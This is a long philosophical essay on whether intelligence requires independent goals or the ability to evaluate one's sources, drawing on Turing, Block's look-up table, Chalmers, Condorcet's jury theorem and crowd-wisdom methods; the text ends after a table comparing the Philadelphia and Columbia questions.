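# Does intelligence require independent goals or evaluation of how beliefs are formed?

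## What the dispute is about

Philosophers and scientists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. The spread of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, has given the disagreement some practical importance. These programs answer questions about law, medicine and mathematics, often correctly. They learned to do this largely from text that people wrote, and they mostly act only when prompted. Some philosophers say that this can be enough for intelligence. Others say that an intelligent system must also be able to examine how it formed its beliefs, or must have goals of its own, or both.

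Suppose a "majority-view system" has an enormous store of sources and answers every question with whatever most of them say. It gives a careful survey and a copied rumour equal weight, and never checks whether a hundred sources all took their claim from the same place. It has no goals of its own and does nothing until the next question arrives. Suppose also that the majority is usually right about the things people ask, so the system's answers are mostly good. One observer will call it intelligent, because a person who answered that well on that many subjects would seem very bright. Another will say that the people who wrote the sources did the thinking and the system only counted. A third may not care where the answers came from, but still deny that the system is intelligent because it isn't trying to do anything.

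Such a system can get even a sum wrong. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing gives a sample dialogue in which the player adds 34957 to 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing may have included the error deliberately, since a human player would be slow and sometimes wrong. A majority-view system whose only sources for that sum were copies of Turing's paper would answer 105621 every time, because all its sources would agree. A pocket calculator would give the correct answer, but hardly anyone thinks calculators are intelligent.

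### Three positions

The *performance view* is that whether a system is intelligent depends only on what it can do across many tasks. The *evaluation requirement* is the claim that a system is intelligent only if it can assess how it formed its beliefs. The *goal requirement* is the claim that a system is intelligent only if it has goals of its own.

The performance view requires success "across many tasks", which excludes the calculator. This requirement also means that the majority-view system does not automatically qualify as intelligent. When no source has answered a question, there is no majority view to report, and a system that fails on every new problem may not qualify even when judged only on performance.

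The requirement is only that a system "can assess" how its beliefs are formed, because very few people would count as intelligent if intelligence required constant checking. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people who take the AI-written summary at the top of a Google search as their answer believe it without asking about its source, and that this is not necessarily bad. These people could still ask where the summary came from, which the majority-view system could not do. A goal is not the system's "own" if a designer or user sets it, or if the system adopts it only as a means to such a goal.

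One can accept either requirement and reject the other. Consider a research program that works only on questions its user sets, but grades its sources, notices when two of them share an origin, and withdraws answers that no longer look sound. It meets the evaluation requirement but not the goal requirement. A crow that hides food and comes back for it meets only the goal requirement, because it wants something on its own account but presumably never wonders how it came to believe that the food is under the leaves. The requirements may still be connected. One checks a belief in order to get it right, so an evaluator seems to need at least one aim, although a designer could have supplied it.

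Not everyone who rejects the performance view holds one of these two requirements. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related argument that rising benchmark scores are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks do not test for all of them.

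### Knowledge, rationality, understanding and consciousness

Rapaport deliberately uses one capitalised word, "Intelligent", to cover thinking, understanding and intellect. This suits a discussion of Turing, who seems to have treated thinking and intelligence as much the same. But it is less useful for asking what intelligence requires, because someone may show that a system lacks thinking, understanding or intellect and then conclude that it lacks intelligence.

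Knowledge is easily confused with intelligence, more so than anything else. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, the host Brian Leiter argued that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges often leave reasons out of their written opinions, and a model that learns from the opinions is never exposed to them. One contributor answered that this looked like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. Leiter replied that it does make the models less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing. The contributor seems to be right on this narrow point, since a brilliant lawyer newly arrived from abroad would make the same mistake.

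Rationality concerns whether beliefs fit the evidence and actions fit one's aims. A gifted surgeon who smokes and tells himself that the statistics do not apply to him is intelligent but irrational about smoking. Cases like his are hard to reconcile with definitions of intelligence that require a lot of self-criticism.

Turing illustrates understanding with the oral examination, which shows whether a candidate grasps something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". A student may recite a proof perfectly and be unable to say why the third line is there, yet be quick at other things. Consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, is even more clearly distinct from intelligence. A newborn baby feels pain long before it can solve a problem. Conversely, a contributor to Leiter Reports thought one could ask whether AI systems act skilfully without first settling whether they are conscious.

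### How a language model is made

The majority-view system is hypothetical, but people often describe real language models similarly, as "the average of the internet". Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, traces this slogan to a feature of the first stage of the models' training.

In that stage, called pretraining, engineers feed the program a vast body of text divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position the program assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the program gave to the actual token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to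 lower the average penalty. The average is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If one token follows a phrase 70 percent of the time and another follows it 30 percent of the time, the best forecast gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

So a base model does track what people write, but "it repeats what most people say" is only loosely true even of a base model. The forecast depends on the preceding words, so a base model given the opening of a flat-earth pamphlet will tend to keep arguing that the earth is flat, whatever most people think. Lin also separates the distribution a model has learned from the samples users see, which depend on how the program picks from that distribution. In the 70/30 case, always taking the most likely continuation gives the majority's version every time, while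 picking at random in proportion to the forecast gives the minority's version three times in ten. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the more likely continuation even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the majority's share to about 84 percent. Only a program that always takes the most likely continuation resembles the majority-view system, and then only for texts that begin the same way.

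Most products use a base model that developers have put through post-training. They train it on instructions paired with good responses, then have people rate its answers and train it to produce the kind they prefer. Lin stresses that these steps change the same weights that hold what the model learned from text, so they are not a detachable filter on top of a neutral core. A contributor to Leiter Reports describes a more recent method, reinforcement learning from verified rewards. The model works through many problems whose answers a program can check, writing out intermediate steps, and the training strengthens whatever reliably leads to a correct result.

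The slogan fits these later stages badly because the target is no longer how often a statement occurs in text. In pretraining, every copy of Turing's dialogue pushes the model towards 105621 as the answer to his sum, whereas training on checkable sums rewards only 105721, even if no document contains it. Human ratings are a mixed case because raters may prefer what most people already believe. The model would then again be learning a majority's view, though the majority would be that of a small, selected group. Automatic checks are much easier to build for arithmetic and code than for history or ethics, so the influence of received opinion probably varies by subject.

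### From Turing to the *Nature* comment

Turing opened his 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" He refused to answer it by studying how people use the words, because that would lead to something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

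In the same passage, Turing predicted that before the year 2000 the use of words and "general educated opinion" would change so much that people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. Both sides now quote the phrase. Turing was predicting how people would talk, not whether they would be right. Out of context, the phrase can look like an appeal to educated opinion as the judge of whether machines think, but he had just dismissed the poll and called the original question too meaningless to discuss. Rapaport reads the sentence as two forecasts. He thinks the use of words has changed, since ordinary people talk to AI systems and treat them as they would a knowledgeable human. He thinks educated opinion has not yet followed, because experts who probe the systems still find important features of intelligence missing.

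Turing is a doubtful authority on what intelligence requires. Rapaport finds the words "intelligence" and "intelligent" in only two places in Turing's paper after its title. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper, said it was meant less as penetrating philosophy than as "propaganda" to get philosophers and scientists to take the machines seriously.

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in which two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argue that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Their position is close to the performance view, in that they infer general intelligence from behaviour in machines as we do in people. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, reports that they sort the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert work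 such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads, and revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. They claim that current models have reached the lower two. Johnson also describes a separate experiment from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, well above Turing's threshold. Chen, Belkin and colleagues discuss goals only briefly. They concede that current models do not form independent goals, but reply, with a comparison to the Oracle of Delphi, that "intelligence does not require autonomy".

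That sentence drew some of the sharpest replies. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner thought general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in novel situations, and complained that the comment barely argues against this. A contributor to Leiter Reports went further and held that intelligence is goal-directed competence, where the goals belong to the system itself. Nobody in either discussion states the evaluation requirement outright. The closest are a complaint on Leiter Reports that language models have no notion of truth and falsity, and a remark on Daily Nous that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her own answers are likely to be weak and a language model could not. Other readers thought the comment was plainly right. These are blog replies, often a few lines long, and are useful mainly as a record of where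 informed readers disagree.

### Is the quarrel only about a word?

Some of the dispute may be verbal. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression means and the rest of their disagreement arises wholly from that. His best-known example comes from William James. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them, and the parties disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being to the north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its side, then behind, and once the parties see this, they have nothing left to argue about.

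Chalmers tests whether a dispute is about a word by barring the word and its undisputed synonyms, then looking for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about. The sentence has to be part of the original dispute, which means roughly that if reasonable parties agreed on whether it is true, this would lead them to agree on the original question too. If there is such a sentence, they can argue about that instead; otherwise, the dispute was probably about the word. Chalmers allows an exception for terms so basic that no other vocabulary can express the issue, but he thinks these are rare.

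For questions of the form "What is X?", his shortcut is to give each side's definition its own subscript. Let intelligence₁ be broad competence, intelligence₂ be broad competence plus the ability to assess one's own beliefs, and intelligence₃ be broad competence plus goals of one's own. Everyone can agree that the majority-view system lacks intelligence₂ and intelligence₃, because it is described as lacking both. Whether any disagreement remains depends on who is arguing. If two people agree on how well the system would do at every task, who deserves credit for its answers and how far to trust it, but only one of them calls it intelligent, their dispute is verbal, like the one about the squirrel.

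Most of the disputants disagree about more than the definition of intelligence. The defender of the goal requirement on Leiter Reports claims that in open-ended situations nobody has specified the task in advance, so a system without its own goals has no way to choose one. This is a claim about what such systems can do, and its truth does not depend on how intelligence is defined. Nor does the definition settle whether a system that cannot judge its sources makes errors that adding more sources will not fix. There is also a dispute about credit, with one contributor holding that the intelligence belongs to the people whose work the software aggregates. In Chalmers's terms the dispute is partly verbal, but enough of it is not verbal to be worth arguing about.

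Even the verbal part of the dispute may matter. The usual view, as Cohnitz (2020) describes it in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, is that the parties should declare a merely verbal dispute over. But Chalmers notes that people cannot simply set aside a dispute about "torture", or about a term in a contract, because too much depends on whether the label applies. "Intelligent" may be a similar word. A contributor to Leiter Reports thought that people care whether AI systems are intelligent largely because they need to decide whether they owe those systems moral consideration. The same discussion mentions contract clauses at OpenAI that the arrival of artificial general intelligence would trigger.

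### One capacity or many

Behind the choice of definition lies an older disagreement about whether intelligence is a single thing. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish realists, for whom there is one universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees, from pluralists, for whom there are many capacities with no common scale. Plenty of researchers fall somewhere between. The realist's clearest statement is a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

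$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ runs over all the environments in a set *E*, *V* is how well the agent does in each environment, and *w* is that environment's weight. The sum is the agent's intelligence, which Legg and Hutter describe as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition doesn't support the goal requirement, because success at goals set by somebody else raises the score just as much.

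Pluralists doubt that the sum measures anything. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled, which works very well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. Pluralists think it is confused to ask whether the ant is a better navigator than an animal that steers by landmarks. But as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge, if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

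Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, avoid that result. They still define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but they reject measuring it with a single score. They argue that if one formula rates a system at 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different number, because any way of listing and weighting all the possible tasks is arbitrary. Psychologists have long had a similar debate about *g*, the general factor that some of them infer from people's scores on different mental tests. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, AI researchers have largely ignored that debate in conducting their own.

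In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus applies this to the *Nature* comment. He writes that human-level intelligence is best thought of as "a tangle of related things", so the answer to the comment's title question may be yes in one sense and no in another. If he is right, whether intelligence requires goals or self-evaluation also depends on which ability is meant. Naming the capital of Peru requires neither. Weighing two witnesses who contradict each other seems to require source evaluation almost by definition, and goals of one's own seem most relevant to deciding what is worth investigating next. A realist who wants a single answer has to say how much each of these abilities should count, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think nobody can justify such a weighting.

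## Whether correct answers are enough: the look-up table

The main argument for the performance view starts from how people judge one another. People talk to a colleague, watch her handle problems, and conclude that she is intelligent because that best explains what they see. They do this without examining her brain. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Chen and colleagues think the same rule should apply to machines. In passages that Daily Nous quotes, they write that no single test is definitive "but evidence accumulates", and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for current models.

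They don't define intelligence strictly, but start from a common informal definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and refine it with examples "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". They also criticise sceptics who respond to each new success by predicting failure just beyond it, which they consider dogma rather than science. This criticism applies to much past scepticism, but not to a sceptic who accepts every success, including future ones, and asks what produced them.

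### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine designed to raise this question. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. In Block's example, a large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down whatever one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. They then record these strings on tape.

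When a judge types a first sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It does nothing else. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". As an argument against the performance view, the example runs like this:

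1. If the performance view is true, any system that would respond sensibly to whatever anyone typed is intelligent.
2. The machine would respond sensibly to whatever anyone typed.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So the performance view is false.

Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. Neither the one-hour limit nor the restriction to typing is essential. The programmers could prepare for a test of any length, and no human could pass one that lasted five hundred years. Sense organs can deliver only so many distinguishable signals in a given time, so in principle a bigger table could run a robot.

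Chen and colleagues think people would regard an entity that never moved but answered any question accurately as profoundly intelligent, and they treat the Oracle of Delphi as an example. Block's table would be another if its makers filled it with accurate answers. Whether the oracle is a clear case of intelligence therefore depends on how it gets its answers.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the look-up table as an objection to the comment within hours of its publication, in the discussion on Daily Nous. He thought the informal definition failed immediately, because a large enough table could do any task done through a keyboard and nobody would call it intelligent. The philosopher Edward Feser has made the related objection that the comment's definition does not distinguish intelligence from mimicry. Chen and colleagues require depth as well as breadth, and Johnson explains depth as strong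 performance rather than superficial engagement. But programmers could make the table's replies as deep as they liked.

Premise 3 is an intuition, and a defender of the performance view could reject it on the grounds that our intuitions about look-up tables come from phone books and may be worthless when the table is unimaginably large. But Block seems right that the intuition comes from the extreme simplicity of what the machine does with its recordings, which adding more recordings does not change.

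### Whether the table's size matters

Suppose a conversation is 1,000 characters long, perhaps two hundred words, and the keyboard has 30 symbols. The number of possible strings is

$$30^{1000} = 10^{1000 \times \log_{10} 30} \approx 10^{1477}$$

Block estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

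Most of the 10^1477 strings are gibberish, so the table could be smaller. Block also describes a version arranged as a tree, in which the programmers store only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the characters and only two symbols could sensibly come next at each point, the tree would still need 2^500 branches, or about 10^150, which is too many to store on a tape.

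Block replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. If someone claims that being intelligent *is* having the capacity to respond sensibly, one coherent case of that capacity without intelligence refutes the claim, even if physics forbids anyone to build it. Maudlin likewise calls the machine's size "beside the point". He adds that language models have now shown that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the visible universe. But this assumes language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

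The impossible size of Block's look-up table is irrelevant only if his opponent is defining intelligence. The claim that intelligence consists in good performance is therefore vulnerable to his argument. But if we infer intelligence as the best explanation of the behaviour we observe, the table is not a serious rival explanation, because physics rules it out. Someone who has a long, varied and sensible conversation with a machine has no reason to worry that it is using such a table. Chen and colleagues can therefore accept that the table is unintelligent and keep most of their argument, provided they treat good performance as evidence of intelligence rather than as intelligence itself.

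### Knowing where an answer came from

Maudlin also argues, without relying on the table, that inference to the best explanation should use all the available evidence, including how the output came about. He can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery store grew on a plant. If he learned that many people were working hard to make things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. He thinks the same caution is reasonable with machines built by large teams of engineers, and denies that it is a bias in favour of humans. He would be readier to draw the inference for a silicon-based alien, which would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

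Block gives an example of such evidence. Jones plays two grandmasters at the same time, taking black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones is sure either to win one game and lose the other or to draw both. Anyone who saw only the results would think him a superb player, but once they learned his method, which he found in a comic book, they could no longer infer anything about his chess ability from the results.

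Suppose an intelligent speaker almost always talks sensibly for an hour when tested, and an unassisted human without intelligence would do so one time in a thousand. An hour of sensible talk then multiplies the odds that the speaker is intelligent by about a thousand. But if engineers have spent years making machines sound human, an unintelligent machine might pass the same test half the time, and the conversation only doubles the odds.

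Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines a stricter rule, which some scientists recommend because people so readily see minds everywhere. Under this rule, behaviour is not evidence of a cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. Without that feature, the multiplier in the example would be exactly one. The rule goes too far, because it implies that if two machines both lacked the feature, one that passed every test would be no more likely to have the ability than one that failed them all. Maudlin needs only the weaker claim that origins affect how much the behaviour counts as evidence.

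His fruit analogy also has a limit. A wax apple looks real, but nobody can eat it. If an imitation also tasted right, fed people and grew into a tree when planted, it would be hard to argue that it only looked like an apple. Small talk is fairly easy to fake, but a working computer program is much harder, because the easiest way to pass all the checks may be to solve the problem.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* replying to the comment, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a stronger version of the argument about origins. He argues that only the human mind is a black box, and that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do. In his view, we already have a sufficient explanation of what language models do, which is the statistical optimisation of token prediction. He thinks we would need evidence that a machine's known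 mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour to establish that it was generally intelligent.

No machine could supply that evidence, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. Vannacci accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but his test would exclude it. By the same test, people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscience was complete. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make a similar point in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* when they joke that this style of reasoning makes humans "just next-child producers", since evolution selected them for reproduction.

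It is also doubtful that anyone knows the mechanism in the relevant sense. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from how a model was trained that it only predicts tokens. The training objective shaped the model, but we can't tell from the objective alone what computations the model learned to perform. Leon Bergen, the linguist among the comment's four authors, tells Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". This somewhat weakens Vannacci's claim to have a sufficient explanation. It also means Bergen and his co-authors can't rule out, by examining the models' internals, that some of the success comes from uninteresting processes.

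### Compression and new cases

If no table could be big enough, a machine of ordinary size that converses well can't be looking up whole conversations. It must exploit patterns, so that a limited store covers an unlimited range of questions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a similar objection to Block, and proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly *in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search*. Block correctly answered that this concedes his main point, because the added condition concerns how the machine works inside. He also suggested that a trimmed table with some conversational tricks might keep up a conversation long enough to do as well as a distracted human, which is much less convincing given the numbers above.

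However, compression is not enough for intelligence. A calculator that adds any two numbers of up to ten digits replaces a table of about 10^20 entries with a short rule, and it gives correct answers to sums that nobody has tried before. Yet it is not intelligent even on the performance view, because it does only one kind of task. A thousand separate calculators in a box would not obviously be intelligent either.

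Real language models fall somewhere between the table and whatever intelligent systems do. Millière and Buckner report that the models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only so much and also produce text found nowhere in their training data. They conclude that the models are not literally Block's machine. New text alone is weak evidence of anything better than a table, since joining the first half of one sentence to the second half of another also produces new text. The grammatical experiments they describe are more informative. Models trained only on sentences with the verb next to its subject still made the two agree when many words came between them. In other studies, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, which made the model worse at agreement. So the models were using something like a rule, at least for this modest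 task.

Small look-up tables are a realistic possibility, even though Block's is not. A model trained on an exam's questions and answers can score well by recall, and a contributor to Leiter Reports says that many people suspect this happens widely. The usual sign is that the model answers the published question correctly but fails on a trivial variation. Hussain and colleagues caution that people who blame memory often give no evidence of how much a model relies on it, and forget that humans also use memory on supposed tests of reasoning. Both points seem fair. Remembering a rare case does not make a doctor less intelligent, although she would be less intelligent if remembering were all she could do.

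### Who supplied the intelligence

One could accept that Block's machine is stupid and still say that its answers reveal its programmers' intelligence. If the machine prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, and a colleague may say, "Jones thought of that pun—he is so clever." On this view, someone who infers intelligence from the machine's behaviour is mistaken only in attributing it to the machine rather than to the programmers.

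Block accepts the point about the pun, but does not think that every machine owes its intelligence to its makers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, what it then worked out would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own despite their parents' efforts. The makers' contribution also does not explain why the table is unintelligent. Block imagines a cosmic accident that produces an identical look-up machine without any programmers. No one would deserve credit for the puns, and the machine would still be unintelligent because it would only be matching strings.

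According to a remark on Leiter Reports, the people whose work the software aggregates are intelligent and the software is not. The people are intelligent, but it does not follow that the software isn't. A historian also takes her facts from other people, and she is intelligent because of what she does with them, such as noticing that two chronicles copied a third or that a witness could not have seen the battle. To show that the software is unintelligent, one has to examine how it aggregates.

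The majority-view system is a good test case. When it answers Turing's sum with 105621, the error is Turing's, just as the pun was Jones's. If it works by matching the exact wording of a question and counting identically worded answers, it is barely better than Block's machine, and the aggregation remark is true of it. Unlike Block's machine, it could exist, because it stores only what people have written.

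Counting views is harder when the sources use different words. One writes that the earth is round, another that sailors see a ship's hull disappear before its mast, and a third that flat maps always distort distances. The system has to work out which of these support the same answer, and that takes something close to understanding them. A majority-view system that did this well might use a fair amount of intelligence to read the sources and almost none to count them. So knowing that a system gives back what most people say is not enough to tell whether it is intelligent, even if one agrees with Block about the table.

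### Which process matters

Block's example makes a good case that the process behind an answer can matter, but it rules out only one sort of process. Block does not require machines to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He thinks his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he wishes he could say more about it.

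The evaluation requirement can be read as an attempt to be more specific, since it names a particular process that the table lacks. But the table would pass any test for that process that consisted only of questions. In some of the recorded conversations, the judge asks how the machine came to believe something, and Aunt Bertha replies that she read it in the newspaper, which is usually careful about such things. In others, the judge asks what she wants, and she says that she would like to go home.

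## When following the majority is a good way to form beliefs

Most people who believe the earth is about 4.5 billion years old believe it because scientists agree about it. Few could say how scientists measured it, and nobody would call them unintelligent for that. So taking its beliefs from others doesn't by itself make the majority-view system unintelligent. It matters how a system forms its beliefs from other people's views, and people use phrases like "following the consensus" for at least four ways of doing this.

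### Four procedures

Suppose someone wants to know whether a village church burned down before 1700, and a hundred documents mention the fire. Ninety are web pages copied from a Victorian guidebook, which dates the fire before 1700. The other ten are old letters and diaries by people who never saw one another's accounts. Two of these also date it before 1700, and eight date it later.

*Counting* repetitions gives 92 to 8 for the earlier date. This is what the majority-view system does.

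A base model *predicts* what people will say, so it might give the guidebook's date after the opening of a tourist brochure and the later date after the opening of a scholarly footnote. In The Climate Brink's *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather uses that name for language models, but adds that their consensus "isn't a vote of experts". He finds that even Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is surprisingly accurate about climate change and vaccines. But when xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, it began to produce racist and antisemitic claims. Hausfather attributes this to texts that describe themselves as politically incorrect, which often contain such views. The instruction changed which texts the model's answers resembled, even though nobody's opinions had changed.

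*Weighing* sources means giving each one influence according to how reliable it is and how independent it is of the others. Someone who weighs the documents about the church will give the ninety web pages together only as much influence as one guidebook.

*Explaining* the agreement means asking why the sources agree, and whether the best answer involves the claim being true. The ninety pages agree because their authors copied the guidebook, so they would agree even if it were wrong. This procedure is useful when nobody knows how reliable each source is, because shared mistakes often reveal copying. If a hundred people separately added Turing's two numbers, some would get the sum wrong, but they would be unlikely to all get the same wrong answer, 105621. Editors of ancient texts similarly use shared errors to work out which scribes copied which manuscripts.

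Weighing and explaining involve evaluating sources, unlike counting and predicting. Counting can still work well when the sources happen to be independent and about equally good.

### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how well following the majority can work. In his theorem, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of being right. The members also judge independently, so if we already know the correct answer, knowing how one member voted doesn't help us predict how another did. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

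With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

When judges vote independently, the majority is right more often than a single judge if each judge is right more than half the time, and less often if each is right less than half the time. If each of three judges is right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. A majority of eleven such judges would be right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2 percent.

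The gain disappears if even one of the three judges always copies another. If the second judge always copies the first, those two always form a majority, so the third judge's vote never makes a difference and the group is right 60 percent of the time, the same as the first judge alone.

Real groups rarely meet Condorcet's conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence of voters "notoriously violated" and reject the conclusion that huge crowds are infallible. They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. Suppose, for example, 80 percent of questions are ordinary, and each person gets them right 70 percent of the time. The other 20 percent are misleading, and each person gets them right only 30 percent of the time. One person will be right on 62 percent of the questions, and a majority of three on about 67 percent.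 A very large crowd will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it can never do better than 80 percent.

The same example illustrates a tension between two of Condorcet's conditions, independence and competence, which *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes as fundamental. Across all the questions, everyone is competent, being right 62 percent of the time. But their judgements are not independent, because one person's mistake suggests that the question is misleading and that others probably got it wrong too. On the misleading questions alone, the judgements can be independent, but nobody is competent.

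The majority-view system is worse off than a crowd of voters, because it counts documents and one person can write a thousand of them.

### When most of the reports are copies

The documents about the church show how much copying can matter. Suppose we think the two dates are equally likely before we read anything. The guidebook is right about such things 60 percent of the time, and each letter or diary is right 70 percent of the time. Let A be the claim that the fire happened before 1700.

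The guidebook multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Its ninety copies add nothing. Each letter or diary multiplies the odds of the date it supports by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Two of the eight that contradict A cancel the two that support it, which leaves six:

$$\frac{P(\text{not-}A)}{P(A)} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 161.4 \times 0.667 \approx 108$$

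The odds against A are about 108 to 1, so A is false with a probability of about 99 percent, even though 92 of the hundred documents support it and only 8 oppose it. Someone who overlooked the copying and treated all hundred as independent sources, each 60 percent reliable, would calculate odds of about 600 trillion to one in favour of A, and so be nearly certain of the wrong answer.

The conclusion depends heavily on where the web pages came from. If thirteen of the ninety were written by people who had investigated for themselves, with a reliability of 0.6 each, and the rest were copied from those thirteen, A would be slightly more likely than not. The ninety pages could look exactly the same in both cases, so counting them would not reveal the difference.

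The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues in *Experts* (2001) that a novice who faces disagreeing experts should not simply side with the larger group. His argument centers on followers who believe whatever their leader believes. Once we know what the leader thinks, such a follower is certain to agree, whether the leader is right or wrong. His agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the leader is right by 1/1, which leaves them unchanged, and adding a million followers like him would not change them either.

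In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady accepts that following the majority is often a bad idea, but argues that beliefs can sometimes add evidence even when they are not independent. Cases in which followers choose their leader carefully seem to support him. Suppose a hospital compares six laboratories, picks one, and then passes on its results without checking them. If we already know how reliable the laboratory is, the hospital's agreement with a particular result adds no evidence. If we don't, the hospital's choice is some evidence that the laboratory is good. Similarly, the ninety web pages would be stronger evidence if their authors had compared several guidebooks before copying one. So the number of followers can matter, but only if the followers could tell a good leader from a bad one.

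### When most people are honestly wrong

A majority can be wrong even when nobody has copied anyone else. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. A standard remedy is to give more weight to confident people, but that doesn't help much here because those who say yes and those who say no are about equally confident.

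In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a different remedy. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. This "surprisingly popular" answer may have only minority support.

To see why this could work, suppose 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent say yes even though it isn't. If people know both percentages but don't know which situation they are in, they will predict that between 60 and 90 percent will say yes. The actual figure is 60 percent, so "yes" is less common than predicted and "no" is more common, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

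Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even when everyone reasons perfectly. Their proof uses idealised versions of the Philadelphia question and the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The table gives the numbers in their model. The average predictions are derived from those of the yes voters and the no voters.

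| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

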